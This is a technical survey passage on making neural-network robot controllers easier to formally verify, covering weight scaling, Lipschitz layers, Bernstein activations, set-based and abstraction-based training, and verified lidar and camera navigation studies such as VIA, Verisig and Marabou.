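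None of these experiments measures how much worse a robot performs with a smaller policy network. The hidden width of 26 that He and colleagues chose, for example, may be enough for some tasks but not for others.

### Smaller weights

Smaller weights reduce the growth factor in the remainder recursion, but in a ReLU network, growth depends on the combined effect of the layers. For example, dividing one layer's weights and biases by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs and interval bounds unchanged.

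An appendix to the abstraction-based training paper tests how weight size affects Verisig 2.0 by starting training from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of smaller ones. Verisig 2.0's enclosures became very loose on every task except one, and on one task it could not finish. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the absolute weights into each neuron in a layer of 100 neurons add up to about 8. A remainder that Verisig 2.0 encloses in a box after every layer could therefore grow about 500-fold over three layers, even though each layer leaves the length of a typical input roughly unchanged.

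The networks that started from smaller weights still reached the best reward for their tasks, so the networks that were easier to verify had no obvious disadvantage on these problems with two to six state variables. A task that requires abrupt reactions might be different, because limiting the weights also limits how steeply the action can change.

### Layers that cannot amplify distances

A network's Lipschitz constant L limits how far its output can move per unit of input distance. Designers can control L by using 1-Lipschitz layers, which never increase the distance between two inputs. Rotations, reflections and any other weight matrices whose largest stretching factor is at most 1 have this property, as do ReLU and tanh. A network built only from such parts has L = 1, and the designer can scale its output to get a larger L.

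The proof takes a single multiplication. If 25 observations can each be wrong by 0.01, the input moves by a distance of at most 0.05, and the output changes by at most 0.05·L, regardless of the network's width or depth. The same L applies to every reading the robot takes, so a program needs to compute it only once. For an ordinary network, multiplying the layers' largest stretching factors together also gives a bound very quickly, but that bound can be far too large.

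Even the exact value of L may be too coarse for a safety margin, because it describes the steepest part of the policy. Suppose the turning rate has to change by 1 radian per second close to an obstacle when one distance changes by 0.2 metres. L must then be at least 5, and the bound allows the turning rate to vary by ±0.25 around every reading, a range 0.5 wide, even in open space, where the policy hardly reacts. The sets that He and colleagues computed separately for each state had an average width of 0.087. If the designer has left a margin of 0.1, the global bound is too wide to prove safety, but a local bound often could.

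Making every layer 1-Lipschitz also prevents a ReLU network from representing some functions that are themselves 1-Lipschitz, such as |x|. A first layer can map x to the pair x/√2 and −x/√2 without stretching distances. ReLU then sets one of the two to zero, and a last layer with both weights equal to 1/√2 outputs |x|/2, which has half the required slope. If the activation sorts the pair instead, it outputs |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and a last layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 recovers |x| exactly. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed sorting activations in 2019 to avoid this loss.

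These layers do not help every verifier. The rotations in the earlier wrapping example are 1-Lipschitz, but enclosing the set in a box after each rotation still widens it. To keep intervals from growing, the absolute weights into each neuron must sum to at most 1, a much stricter limit. A 1-Lipschitz design therefore works best with the Lipschitz bound itself or with a method, such as symbolic remainders, that multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values.

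### Smooth activations, ReLU and bounded outputs

Taylor-model programs usually handle ReLU networks faster than tanh ones, because they don't have to approximate stable ReLU neurons. The abstraction-based training paper reports that, on an adaptive cruise control task with six state variables, POLAR took 677 seconds for a tanh controller with four layers of 100 neurons and 58 seconds for a ReLU controller of the same size.

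However, POLAR proved the property for as many tanh controllers as ReLU controllers, 12 of 14 each. On one task it succeeded with the larger tanh network and failed with the larger ReLU network, and on another the result was the reverse. Each network was trained separately, so part of these differences is probably chance. The choice of activation also limits which tools the engineer can use, since some accept only smooth activations and others only piecewise linear ones.

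A bounded output activation, such as tanh or clipping, keeps each action within fixed limits. This limits the effect of error from earlier layers in a closed loop, although it doesn't reduce the error itself. If the action is a velocity between −1 and 1 metre per second and a control step lasts 0.2 seconds, the range of positions widens by at most 0.4 metres per step, even if the bound on the network is useless. The verifier has to apply this limit explicitly. On one task, Verisig 2.0's bound on the action had reached 10⁷ by the time the tool stopped.

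Tanh flattens near its limits, so a policy that often operates there gets only weak training signals and has little fine control over the action. Clipping leaves the action unchanged inside the limits but gives no training signal outside them.

### Bernstein polynomials as activation functions

POLAR approximates an activation with Bernstein polynomials. *DeepBern-Nets* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) uses the polynomial itself as the activation, so it needs no approximation. Each neuron computes a Bernstein polynomial over an input range [l, u]. Training sets the polynomial's coefficients c₀ to cₙ along with the weights, whereas POLAR takes them from samples of a fixed activation. The neuron's output is a weighted average of its coefficients, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest, which a program can find by comparing n + 1 numbers.

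For example, the polynomial x³ + x² − x + 1 has Bernstein coefficients 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 2 on [0, 1]. The smallest and largest coefficients give the bound [0.667, 2], while the true range is about [0.815, 2]. For a smaller interval, the program recomputes the coefficients with a short series of weighted averages. On [0.6, 0.8] they are 0.976, 1.061, 1.184 and 1.352. The bound [0.976, 1.352] is exact because the polynomial increases from 0.976 to 1.352 over that interval.

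The verifier Bern-IBP uses interval arithmetic to pass ranges of possible neuron values from layer to layer. On image classifiers with up to 1.2 million parameters, it took at most 4.5 seconds. It certified between 15% and 89% of the test images, depending on the network and the size of the perturbation, while an ordinary interval program certified none.

This comparison overstates the advantage over ReLU, because both programs analysed Bernstein networks and the ordinary one did not use the coefficients. Plain intervals are already exact for a single ReLU neuron. Bern-IBP also has the same dependency problem as any interval method.

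Khedr and Shoukry's comparison with published ReLU results is more useful. They trained Bernstein networks with six architectures on two data sets, using two perturbation sizes for each and adding a penalty for loose bounds. They then compared the share of images they could certify with the best published figure for a ReLU network of the same design. For the three fully connected architectures, the Bernstein networks certified a larger share in 11 of 12 cases and an equal share in the other. For the three convolutional architectures, they certified a larger share in two cases, an equal share in two and a smaller share in eight. With one convolutional architecture, the ReLU network certified 87% of the digits at the larger perturbation, compared with 72% for the Bernstein network. The fully connected results are encouraging because lidar policies often use that design, though classifying images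 is a different task from steering.

One experiment compared ReLU and Bernstein controllers trained with the same architecture and data for a linear quadrotor model with six state variables. Bern-IBP computed much tighter reachable sets for the Bernstein controller than CROWN and α-CROWN did for the ReLU controller. The experiment changed both the network and the verifier, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the tighter sets.

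Khedr and Shoukry report that computing the ranges during training adds between 0.2 and 5 times the ordinary training time. The coefficients bound a neuron's output only while its input stays within [l, u], so the designer needs to know the limits of every observation in advance. This is easy for a range-finder with a maximum distance but harder for quantities like the speed of another vehicle.

### Training for stable neurons

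Engineers can also keep an ordinary ReLU architecture and train it to have fewer unstable neurons. In 2019, Kai Xiao and colleagues did this by adding the following term to the training error for every neuron whose input lies between l and u:

−tanh(1 + l·u).

When l and u have the same sign, the neuron is stable and their product is positive. The term is about −0.999 for l = 1 and u = 3, and 0 for l = −1 and u = 1. It approaches +1 as the range extends further on both sides of zero. Training lowers the total error, so it pushes neurons towards being always on or always off around each training example.

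In tests on image classifiers, Xiao and colleagues found that making the weights sparse was enough by itself to make some infeasible verification problems feasible. Training for stability made verification a further 4 to 13 times faster.

Stability makes the policy simpler around each reading, because a network with no unstable neurons in a box of inputs is linear there. The linear function can differ between boxes, so how much this restricts the policy depends on how large the boxes are compared with the distances over which its behaviour has to change.

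### Training on sets

*Set-based training* penalises the size of the enclosure directly. In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) pass a zonotope of possible inputs through the network at each training step. Ordinary training computes a single gradient, the direction in which the output should move, whereas in their method every point of the output set has its own gradient. These gradients move the set towards the correct answer and pull its points towards its centre, which makes the set smaller.

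For a single linear layer, if every input can be wrong by up to ε, the output set extends ε times the sum of the absolute weights on either side of its centre, so training the network to shrink the set pushes every weight towards zero. With more layers, the effect on the weights depends on the type of enclosure. Training with interval bounds also penalises pairs of layers whose effects cancel, while training with zonotopes penalises only what remains after the cancellation, plus the error from the activations.

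This helps explain why training with intervals can reduce performance, a problem that Koller and colleagues call over-regularisation. An existing remedy, SABR, achieves better accuracy by training on smaller input sets, but verifying the resulting networks requires branch-and-bound. Koller and colleagues aim for networks that a verifier can handle in one pass without splitting, and they report performance competitive with other robust training methods.

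Manuel Wendl and the same three researchers extended the method to reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards. The policy receives a set of observations and returns a set of actions, and training favours high-reward actions and small sets. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses set computations to train and verify a network at the same time. This network serves as a barrier certificate, a function that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones.

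Albool and Shoukry used a simpler penalty to train a policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They added the average squared width of the action intervals to the usual training loss, much as DiffReach penalises large reachable sets. The policy had 17 inputs, six actions and one hidden layer of 128 Bernstein neurons. When each observation could vary by 0.05 in standardised units, the action intervals extended about 0.046 on either side of their centres, on a scale from −1 to 1.

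The robot still fell in 8 of 50 test runs. A small action set means that the policy reacts predictably to sensor error, but the action it chooses may still be a bad one. Albool and Shoukry report an average reward of 4,339 for the policy, but we would need to compare it with a similar policy trained without the penalty to judge how much the penalty lowered this reward.

### One action for each region of states

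Abstraction-based training divides the state space into a grid of cells and adds a fixed first layer that replaces each state with the limits of its cell. With cells 0.1 wide, for example, the state (0.35, 0.25) becomes the four numbers 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. Every state in the cell gives the same four numbers and therefore the same action, so verification doesn't require bounding the network. The designer can train the rest of the network with standard algorithms.

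To find all the actions for a set of states, the accompanying tool, BBReach, lists the cells that the set touches and runs the network once for each. The result contains no approximation error from the network, whatever the network's size, weights or activations. BBReach then encloses the motion from each cell with a Taylor model and merges neighbouring boxes so that their number doesn't grow at every step, though merging makes the enclosure slightly looser.

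BBReach verified all 28 controllers. The other tools ran on ordinary networks with the same layers and similar rewards, and POLAR verified 24 of these. The table gives single-core times in seconds for two of the tasks.

| Task | Network | POLAR | BBReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 6 state variables | Tanh, 3 × 20 | 84 | 15.4 |
| | Tanh, 4 × 100 | 677 | 15.2 |
| | ReLU, 3 × 20 | 26 | 15.2 |
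| | ReLU, 4 × 100 | 58 | 18.4 |
| Benchmark B5, 3 state variables | Tanh, 3 × 100 | 38 | 13.3 |
| | Tanh, 4 × 200 | 157 | 8.2 |
| | ReLU, 3 × 100 | 7 | 5.8 |
| | ReLU, 4 × 200 | 49 | 13.5 |

POLAR took longer on the larger network in every pair, while BBReach's time showed no consistent trend. BBReach was slower than POLAR on some of the smallest networks. For example, it took 46 seconds on a two-variable task that POLAR finished in 17, because that task used cells only 0.02 wide. The grid added less than 8 seconds to training on each task, and the rewards stayed close to those of ordinary networks.

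The number of cells determines how hard verification is, as network size does in other methods. Suppose the 25 observations of the lidar policy had cells 0.1 wide and errors of ±0.01. Each observation's error interval would then cross a cell boundary about one time in five. If the crossings are independent, a reading touches 1.2²⁵ cells on average, or about 95, which is manageable. In the worst case, every interval crosses a boundary and the reading touches 33.5 million cells. In a closed loop, the range of possible distances is usually much wider than the sensor error, so large cell counts would be more common. The policy also can't respond to differences within a cell, and its action can jump when the robot crosses from one cell to the next.

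### Shrinking a trained network

A designer who has a good large policy can try to derive a smaller one from it. Pruning removes weights or neurons that contribute little. Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate the large one. A proof about the small network applies to the robot only if the robot runs that network, and the designer then has to test the robot's performance with it.

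If the robot keeps the large network, the proof must also bound how far that network's output can differ from the student's. Suppose a verifier shows that, on a given set of inputs, the student's turning rate never exceeds 0.8 and the two networks never differ by more than 0.1. The large network's turning rate then never exceeds 0.9 on those inputs. But proving the 0.1 bound means analysing both networks together, which can be as hard as verifying the large network directly.

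Albool and Shoukry's experiment with TinyBERT, a small language model, shows how strong the evidence can look without such a proof. They distilled its last block and classifier into a Bernstein student that gave the same answer as TinyBERT on 99.2% of the development sentences. They then allowed one word to vary in each of 43 sentences. BernBRS proved that the student's classification stayed the same for 6,320 of the 6,321 candidate words. When they ran TinyBERT on all 6,321, its classification never changed. They state that this is no guarantee for TinyBERT, because they only tested it on those words.

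Ladner and Althoff's sound neuron merging produces a smaller network whose safety proof does carry over to the original. Suppose that, for the inputs being verified, two neurons always output between 0.9 and 1, and the next neuron multiplies them by 0.5 and −0.3. Their combined contribution lies between 0.15 and 0.23, so the program can delete both neurons and add 0.19 ± 0.04 to the next neuron's bias. The smaller network's output set then contains every output of the original, so if that set is safe, the original is safe too.

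Merging neurons makes later layers quicker to process but loses information about how the neurons depend on each other. If the two merged neurons are always equal, their true contribution lies between 0.18 and 0.2, a quarter as wide as the interval that replaced it. The reduced network is valid only for the chosen inputs, so Ladner and Althoff's program repeats the reduction for each new input set during verification. It adjusts how much it merges to keep the bounds tight enough for the proof.

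### Small networks and well-conditioned ones

A smaller network can have looser bounds than a larger one that computes the same function. For example, two networks can both compute h = ReLU(x + 1) for x between −0.01 and 0.01. The first has two copies of this neuron with output weights of 10 and −9, so it computes 10h − 9h = h, and interval arithmetic gives the range 1 ± 0.19. The second has ten copies, each with an output weight of 0.1, and its interval bound is 1 ± 0.01, which is exact. A method that keeps a formula for each neuron would be exact for both networks, because their neurons are stable, but it would lose precision on unstable neurons with large cancelling weights.

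The closest experimental test again comes from BernBRS, which compares bi-Lipschitz training and certified training for Bernstein classifiers. Bi-Lipschitz training limits how unevenly a layer can stretch its inputs. Each weight matrix between hidden layers is a rotation or reflection followed by scaling, with the largest scale factor at most four times the smallest, and the slope of every activation stays between 0.025 and 0.4. Certified training penalises loose interval bounds. The table gives the average coverage (higher is better) for networks with four hidden layers.

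| Data set | Certified, width 100 | Certified, width 500 | Bi-Lipschitz, width 100 | Bi-Lipschitz, width 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

On traffic signs and photographs, the bi-Lipschitz network with 500 neurons per layer had about twice the coverage of the certified network with 100 neurons per layer, although it had nearly seven times as many parameters. On digits, the smaller network was better.

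The certified networks' steep decline with width is weaker evidence than it looks, because Albool and Shoukry trained the wider networks for smaller perturbations. At width 500, the training perturbations were a tenth the size of those at width 100 on digits, and a quarter the size on the other two data sets. Even at width 100, they were only about a third to an eighth of the size used in the test, so certified training might do better if the training and test sizes were closer.

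The wide bi-Lipschitz network also took longer to analyse, at 137 seconds on traffic signs compared with 20 for the narrow certified one. Better conditioning tightened its bounds, but the program still had to process every weight. If a robot has to verify its policy while moving, that time could rule out the wider network even if its bounds are tighter.

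## Verified robot navigation policies

In the closed-loop problems described so far, the network mostly receives the robot's own state, such as its position and speed. A lidar policy instead receives distances, which depend on both the surroundings and where the robot is. To follow such a policy over a whole journey, a verifier needs a map to work out what each laser beam would measure from every position the robot might reach. Without a map, it can only prove facts about one decision or a short series of decisions. Navigation is hard even for a policy that knows its position. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes it as still challenging to find a policy that provably gets through a space with many obstacles.

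### What each laser beam hits

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) used a known map and studied a small racing car that drives along hallways with right-angled turns. The throttle is constant, so the network only steers, and the car reaches about 2.4 metres per second. For a beam at an angle φ from the perpendicular to a wall d metres away, the lidar reads d/cos φ.

This formula can turn a small uncertainty in the car's heading into a very wide range for some of the network's inputs. Suppose the wall is half a metre away and the car turns by one degree. A beam that pointed straight at the wall lengthens by less than a tenth of a millimetre, while a beam at 80 degrees from the perpendicular lengthens from 2.88 to 3.20 metres.

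Near a corner, a beam could hit either of two walls, and each wall has its own formula, so the verifier has to follow both cases. Each case can split again at the next control step. Ivanov and colleagues say that the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of beams. The runs that finished averaged only 1.2 to 2.8 cases, partly because the verifier worked on starting sets at most half a centimetre wide.

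### Verified racing cars that crashed

Ivanov and colleagues trained 16 tanh networks with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. They used the original version of Verisig to check whether the car, starting anywhere in a range 20 centimetres wide, would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, or 70 steering commands.

| Beams | Two layers of 64 | Two layers of 128 |
|---|---|---|
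| 21 | 5 of 6 networks verified | 2 of 6 networks verified |
| 41 | 98 of 100 starting pieces finished | did not finish |
| 61 | did not finish | did not finish |

For the 41-beam network, Verisig split the starting range into 100 pieces and averaged 3.3 hours on each, for a total of about 330 hours of processor time. An 80-core machine could work on many pieces at once, so the elapsed time could be shorter.

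Bounding the network took about 10% of the total time, and the car's motion and the lidar formulas took the rest. Among the TD3 networks with 21 beams, the two verified networks with 128 neurons per layer took 1.0 and 1.7 hours per piece, while the three with 64 neurons per layer took between 1.3 and 2.4 hours. None of the three DDPG networks with 128 neurons per layer could be verified. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that a large, smooth network may be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one.

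They then drove the 12 cars with 21-beam networks in a real hallway of the same dimensions. Shiny surfaces can deflect a laser beam, so the lidar detects nothing there. With most of these surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs were safe, compared with 76 of 120 when they were uncovered. In the uncovered hallway, the two verified DDPG networks were safe in 2 of their 20 runs, while the four DDPG networks that Verisig had failed to verify were safe in 20 of 40.

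The proofs are still correct under their assumption that every beam returns the distance to the wall, but a missing beam can change a reading by several metres. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five beams near the turn, but they could not train a network that handled missing beams.

### Properties that need no map

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, checked single decisions, so they didn't need a map. Their robot, a TurtleBot3, has seven lidar beams. Its neural network takes the lidar readings and the distance and direction to the target, and chooses between moving forward, turning left and turning right. The network has two hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons, small enough for the exact verifier Marabou to handle.

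The collision properties require that the network never output "forward" when one sensor reading shows an obstacle so close that a step forward would hit it and the other readings leave the robot room to turn. The readings can otherwise take any values, so a proof holds in any building, but a violation may involve a combination of readings that a real room would rarely produce. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) uses a similar property for a robot on water, which must never move left when the coastline is close on that side.

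Amir and colleagues trained 780 policies that each succeeded in at least 96% of their training runs. Marabou, an exact verifier, found that 752 of them could drive the robot into an avoidable obstacle. A gradient-based search missed a third of the collision violations that Marabou found, detecting 1,421 of 2,126. Trials on a physical robot confirmed that policies Marabou flagged did misbehave.

The verifier also checked for policies that could keep the robot turning on the spot forever. The robot turns by 30 degrees at a time, which is also the angle between neighbouring beams, so six of the seven old readings reappear after a turn, shifted by one beam. This lets the verifier link consecutive decisions without a map. Only two of the 780 policies satisfied all six collision and loop properties.

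Exact verification slowed down quickly as queries covered more decisions. A collision query involved 32 ReLU neurons and usually took seconds. A query for an endless left-right loop used two copies of the network and usually took minutes. A query for a full circle used 12 copies, or 384 ReLU neurons, and usually took hours. About 9.6% of all queries reached the 12-hour limit, and all of these were full-circle queries.

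### From single starting points to a failure rate

A verifier can usually prove that a robot is safe from some starting points but not from others. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, combine these results into an estimated failure rate. Their example is an underwater robot that has to dock inside a cage without hitting it.

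The method has two levels. Locally, a verifier starts from a small region around one starting point and encloses the robot's path. The region passes if the enclosure never touches the cage. Globally, the method weights each region's result by how often the robot starts there. If the robot starts in regions A, B and C in 70%, 20% and 10% of its missions, and only C fails verification, the estimated failure rate is 10%. Dong and colleagues sampled 500 starting states, so the final figure is a statistical estimate built from local proofs.

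An enclosure that is too loose counts as a failure, even if the robot would have docked safely. With the original POLAR, error accumulated so quickly that almost every starting region looked unsafe, and Dong and colleagues left those results out. Their version skips the Bernstein approximation for stable ReLU neurons, which tightened the enclosures and cut the average time from 128.5 to 6.7 seconds on one core.

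Dong and colleagues ran the comparison in a common Python environment, so the 19-fold speedup may not apply to the program that POLAR's developers released. They also don't mention symbolic remainders, which made the largest difference in POLAR's tests. The rapid growth in error may therefore reflect their implementation more than the Taylor-model method.

From some starting points, the enclosures alternately grew and shrank and stayed small enough for a proof, while from others they expanded until they touched the cage. In the physical trials, the robot started only from points that had passed verification. Dong and colleagues list as limitations that the local proofs need a complete model of the robot and its environment and that the method still does not scale well. They do not report the network's size or number of inputs.

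### How VIA trains and checks a lidar policy

He and colleagues used this optimised POLAR in VIA, the method behind the lidar policy used as an example throughout. Of the policy's 25 observations, 20 are lidar distances, and the others are the distance and direction to the goal and the robot's previous actions. The policy also takes the safety budget as an input.

The budget comes from VIA's training method. Every step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle adds 1 to the run's penalty, and coming within 0.4 metres counts as a collision and ends the run. Many safe-training methods limit the average penalty over all runs, which allows a few very bad runs if the rest are good. VIA limits the average penalty of the worst 10% of runs, a measure known as conditional value-at-risk. The budget starts at an estimate of the penalty that only one run in ten exceeds, and it falls when the robot incurs a penalty.

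Training took place in a simulated 10-by-10-metre arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. He and colleagues then took the recorded test runs and checked every state the robot had passed through:

1. POLAR bounds the forward speed and turning rate the network can give when each observation is wrong by up to 0.01.
2. The program takes the lowest, middle and highest value of each, which makes nine combinations.
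3. It simulates the robot's motion for one control interval under each combination.
4. The state passes if the robot stays more than 0.4 metres from every obstacle in all nine simulations.

The safety rate is the share of states that pass. The check averaged 2.5 seconds per state on ten threads and about 3.8 minutes per run, which implies roughly 90 states per run.

### What the safety rate measures

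He and colleagues compared VIA with six other training methods, all adapted to the same TD3 algorithm and the same network design.

| Method | What training limits | Reached goal | Collided | Average cost | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | nothing | 76.7% | 15.0% | – | 98.4% |
| TD7 | nothing | 78.0% | 12.0% | – | 95.1% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | average cost | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |
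| RCPO | average cost | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | cost of worst runs | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| CVaR-CPO | cost of worst runs | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| VIA | cost of worst runs | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

VIA had the best success, collision and safety rates. In a separate test, limiting the average cost of the worst 90% of runs instead of the worst 10% reduced its success rate to 86%.

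He and colleagues highlight RCPO, which had a lower average cost than VIA but also a lower safety rate, and conclude that reachability verification reveals risks that average cost does not show. This is plausible, but the safety rate does not track collisions closely either. TD3, which has no safety limit, collided in 15% of its runs, yet its safety rate was higher than RCPO's, which collided in 4%. The gap between TD3 and VIA is only 0.7 percentage points, about the same as the variation between training runs.

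The safety rate predicts collisions poorly because it averages over states, while a single bad state can end a run. In the VIA runs that ended in a collision, 94.4% of the states passed. At a safety rate of 99.1%, a run of 90 states contains 0.8 failing states on average.

The physical trials show the same problem. The team ran the trained policy 500 times on a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot, in a laboratory laid out like the simulation. The success rate fell from 98.3% to 90.0%, and the collision rate rose almost fivefold, from 1.7% to 8.0%. The safety rate hardly changed, at 99.2%, and the average width of the action sets rose only slightly, to 0.020 metres per second for speed and 0.099 radians per second for turning rate. The safety rate therefore did not reflect whatever caused the extra collisions, though He and colleagues take its stability as a sign that the verified margins held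 up in the real world. They mention sensor noise and motor delays as difficulties of physical deployment, and the check does not model motor delay.

### What VIA proves

POLAR guarantees its bounds on the action, but the collision check samples only nine actions, and He and colleagues say this does not prove closed-loop safety. For one control interval, sampling probably introduces little error. At half a metre per second, neighbouring sampled turning rates from an action set of average width lead to positions only about a centimetre apart after one second. Requiring slightly more clearance could turn the sampled test into a proof for that interval. A proof for the whole journey would also need a model of the lidar, as in the racing-car study.

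The guaranteed part also depends on the observation error, which He and colleagues set to 0.01 to match the scale of the noise that TD3 adds to actions during training. They did not derive this figure from lidar measurements, and it is far too small to cover a missing beam like those that caused the racing-car crashes.

They also held the safety budget at its starting value during verification. In training, the budget grows by about 1% at every step without a cost, so after 90 such steps it would be about 2.5 times its starting value. If the robot updates the budget in the same way while driving, the network's later inputs lie outside the set that POLAR analysed. Verifying each state with the budget the robot had at that point would fix this without extra computation.

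He and colleagues kept the hidden dimension at 26 because Taylor models require compact networks, but they report no run with a larger one, so they did not measure where verification begins to fail. They also don't give the polynomial order or the number of hidden layers, so nobody can estimate the limit from their figures. POLAR has verified networks with up to 200 neurons per layer, although with fewer inputs, so 26 may be well below what is possible. Because all seven methods used the same small network, the comparison does not show whether a wider policy would have navigated better.

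### Camera images

A greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels has 9,216 values. If each could vary independently, even an order-2 polynomial in those values could have 42 million terms. But in images of a known scene, all the pixels depend on a few quantities, such as the robot's position and heading. Researchers can therefore train a second network to generate the image for each state and feed it to the controller. The verifier then starts from a few uncertain state variables, although it still has to propagate that uncertainty through thousands of pixels.

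Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, did this for four simple tasks, including balancing a pole and braking behind a stopped car. Earlier image generators also took random inputs, which make the images more varied but have no physical meaning. The verifier has to allow for every value of these inputs, including values that produce images the camera would never record. Removing the random inputs made the computed safety margins between 1.9 and 69 times narrower.

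The proofs cover only 20 control steps, and the images still cause most of the remaining looseness. For the pole, the verifier could not decide 8.2% of the starting set within its 800-second time limit, even with a splitting method designed for cameras. Splitting the set by halving the range of every state variable left 21.9% undecided.

The random inputs can be useful if they represent physical quantities. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) train a generator whose extra inputs represent conditions such as lighting, so a proof covers a known range of them. Their main example is a car that must stop before hitting an obstacle. It receives 32-by-32-pixel images and makes 20 braking decisions per second for almost 12 seconds. They divide the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

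With greyscale images and an earlier generator, the verifier settled every cell, whereas the previous best method had left 38% undecided. It proved 6,536 cells safe and found a collision in 3,464. Most of those collisions were unavoidable, because the model's constants put about 31% of the starting region within the car's minimum stopping distance. The calculation took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor, about 880 of them on the last 20% of the cells. With colour images and the new generator, the verifier had settled just over 80% of the cells after 550 hours.

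In a test of three image-reading networks, both size and design affected how much the verifier could prove. In about 10 hours per network, it proved 120 cells safe for a convolutional network with 98,000 parameters, 55 for an attention network with 112,000 and 10 for an attention network with 1.73 million. The largest network was the hardest to verify but also the most accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38 for the other two.

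All of these guarantees apply only to the generated images. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generator on simulated camera frames, and no proof connects its images to those from a real camera. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) does without a generator network. It starts from a three-dimensional scene made of Gaussian splats, which are small, soft-edged blobs of colour, and computes lower and upper limits on each pixel's value over a set of camera positions. The result depends on how well the blobs match the real surroundings.

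### Verified policies and deployed ones

The verified policies' parameter counts can be calculated from the published layer sizes. The count for VIA assumes two hidden layers.

| Study | Inputs | Parameters | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and colleagues | 9 | 483 | 1 to 12 decisions, in any building |
| He and colleagues | 26 | about 1,500 | the action at each recorded state |
| Ivanov and colleagues | 21 or 41 | 5,600–19,500 | 70 decisions in one hallway |
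| Geng and colleagues | 9,216 pixels | 37,000 | 20 decisions with generated images |
| Akinwande and colleagues | 3,072 colour values and speed | 220,000 | 238 decisions with generated images |

The largest network in the table has the simplest task, choosing how hard to brake a car that drives in a straight line. Networks that steer around obstacles are much smaller, and their sensors are also simplified. The racing car's lidar has 1,081 beams, but Verisig could handle no more than 41.

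Deployed robots, however, are moving towards larger models. Manganaris and colleagues describe a shift towards general-purpose robot models whose abilities come from scale, with uses such as household assistants and autonomous vehicles.

Engineers can still test a policy that is too large to verify, or whose weights they cannot see. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) records a robot's runs and scores how well each one follows rules about its behaviour over time, such as turning smoothly. The designer then retrains the policy where it scored badly. On a TurtleBot3, retraining improved compliance with the smoothness rule by 27%. The method works for a network of any size because it does not examine the network's internals, but its scores describe only the recorded runs. The paper leaves open how to choose test runs that would reveal rare failures.
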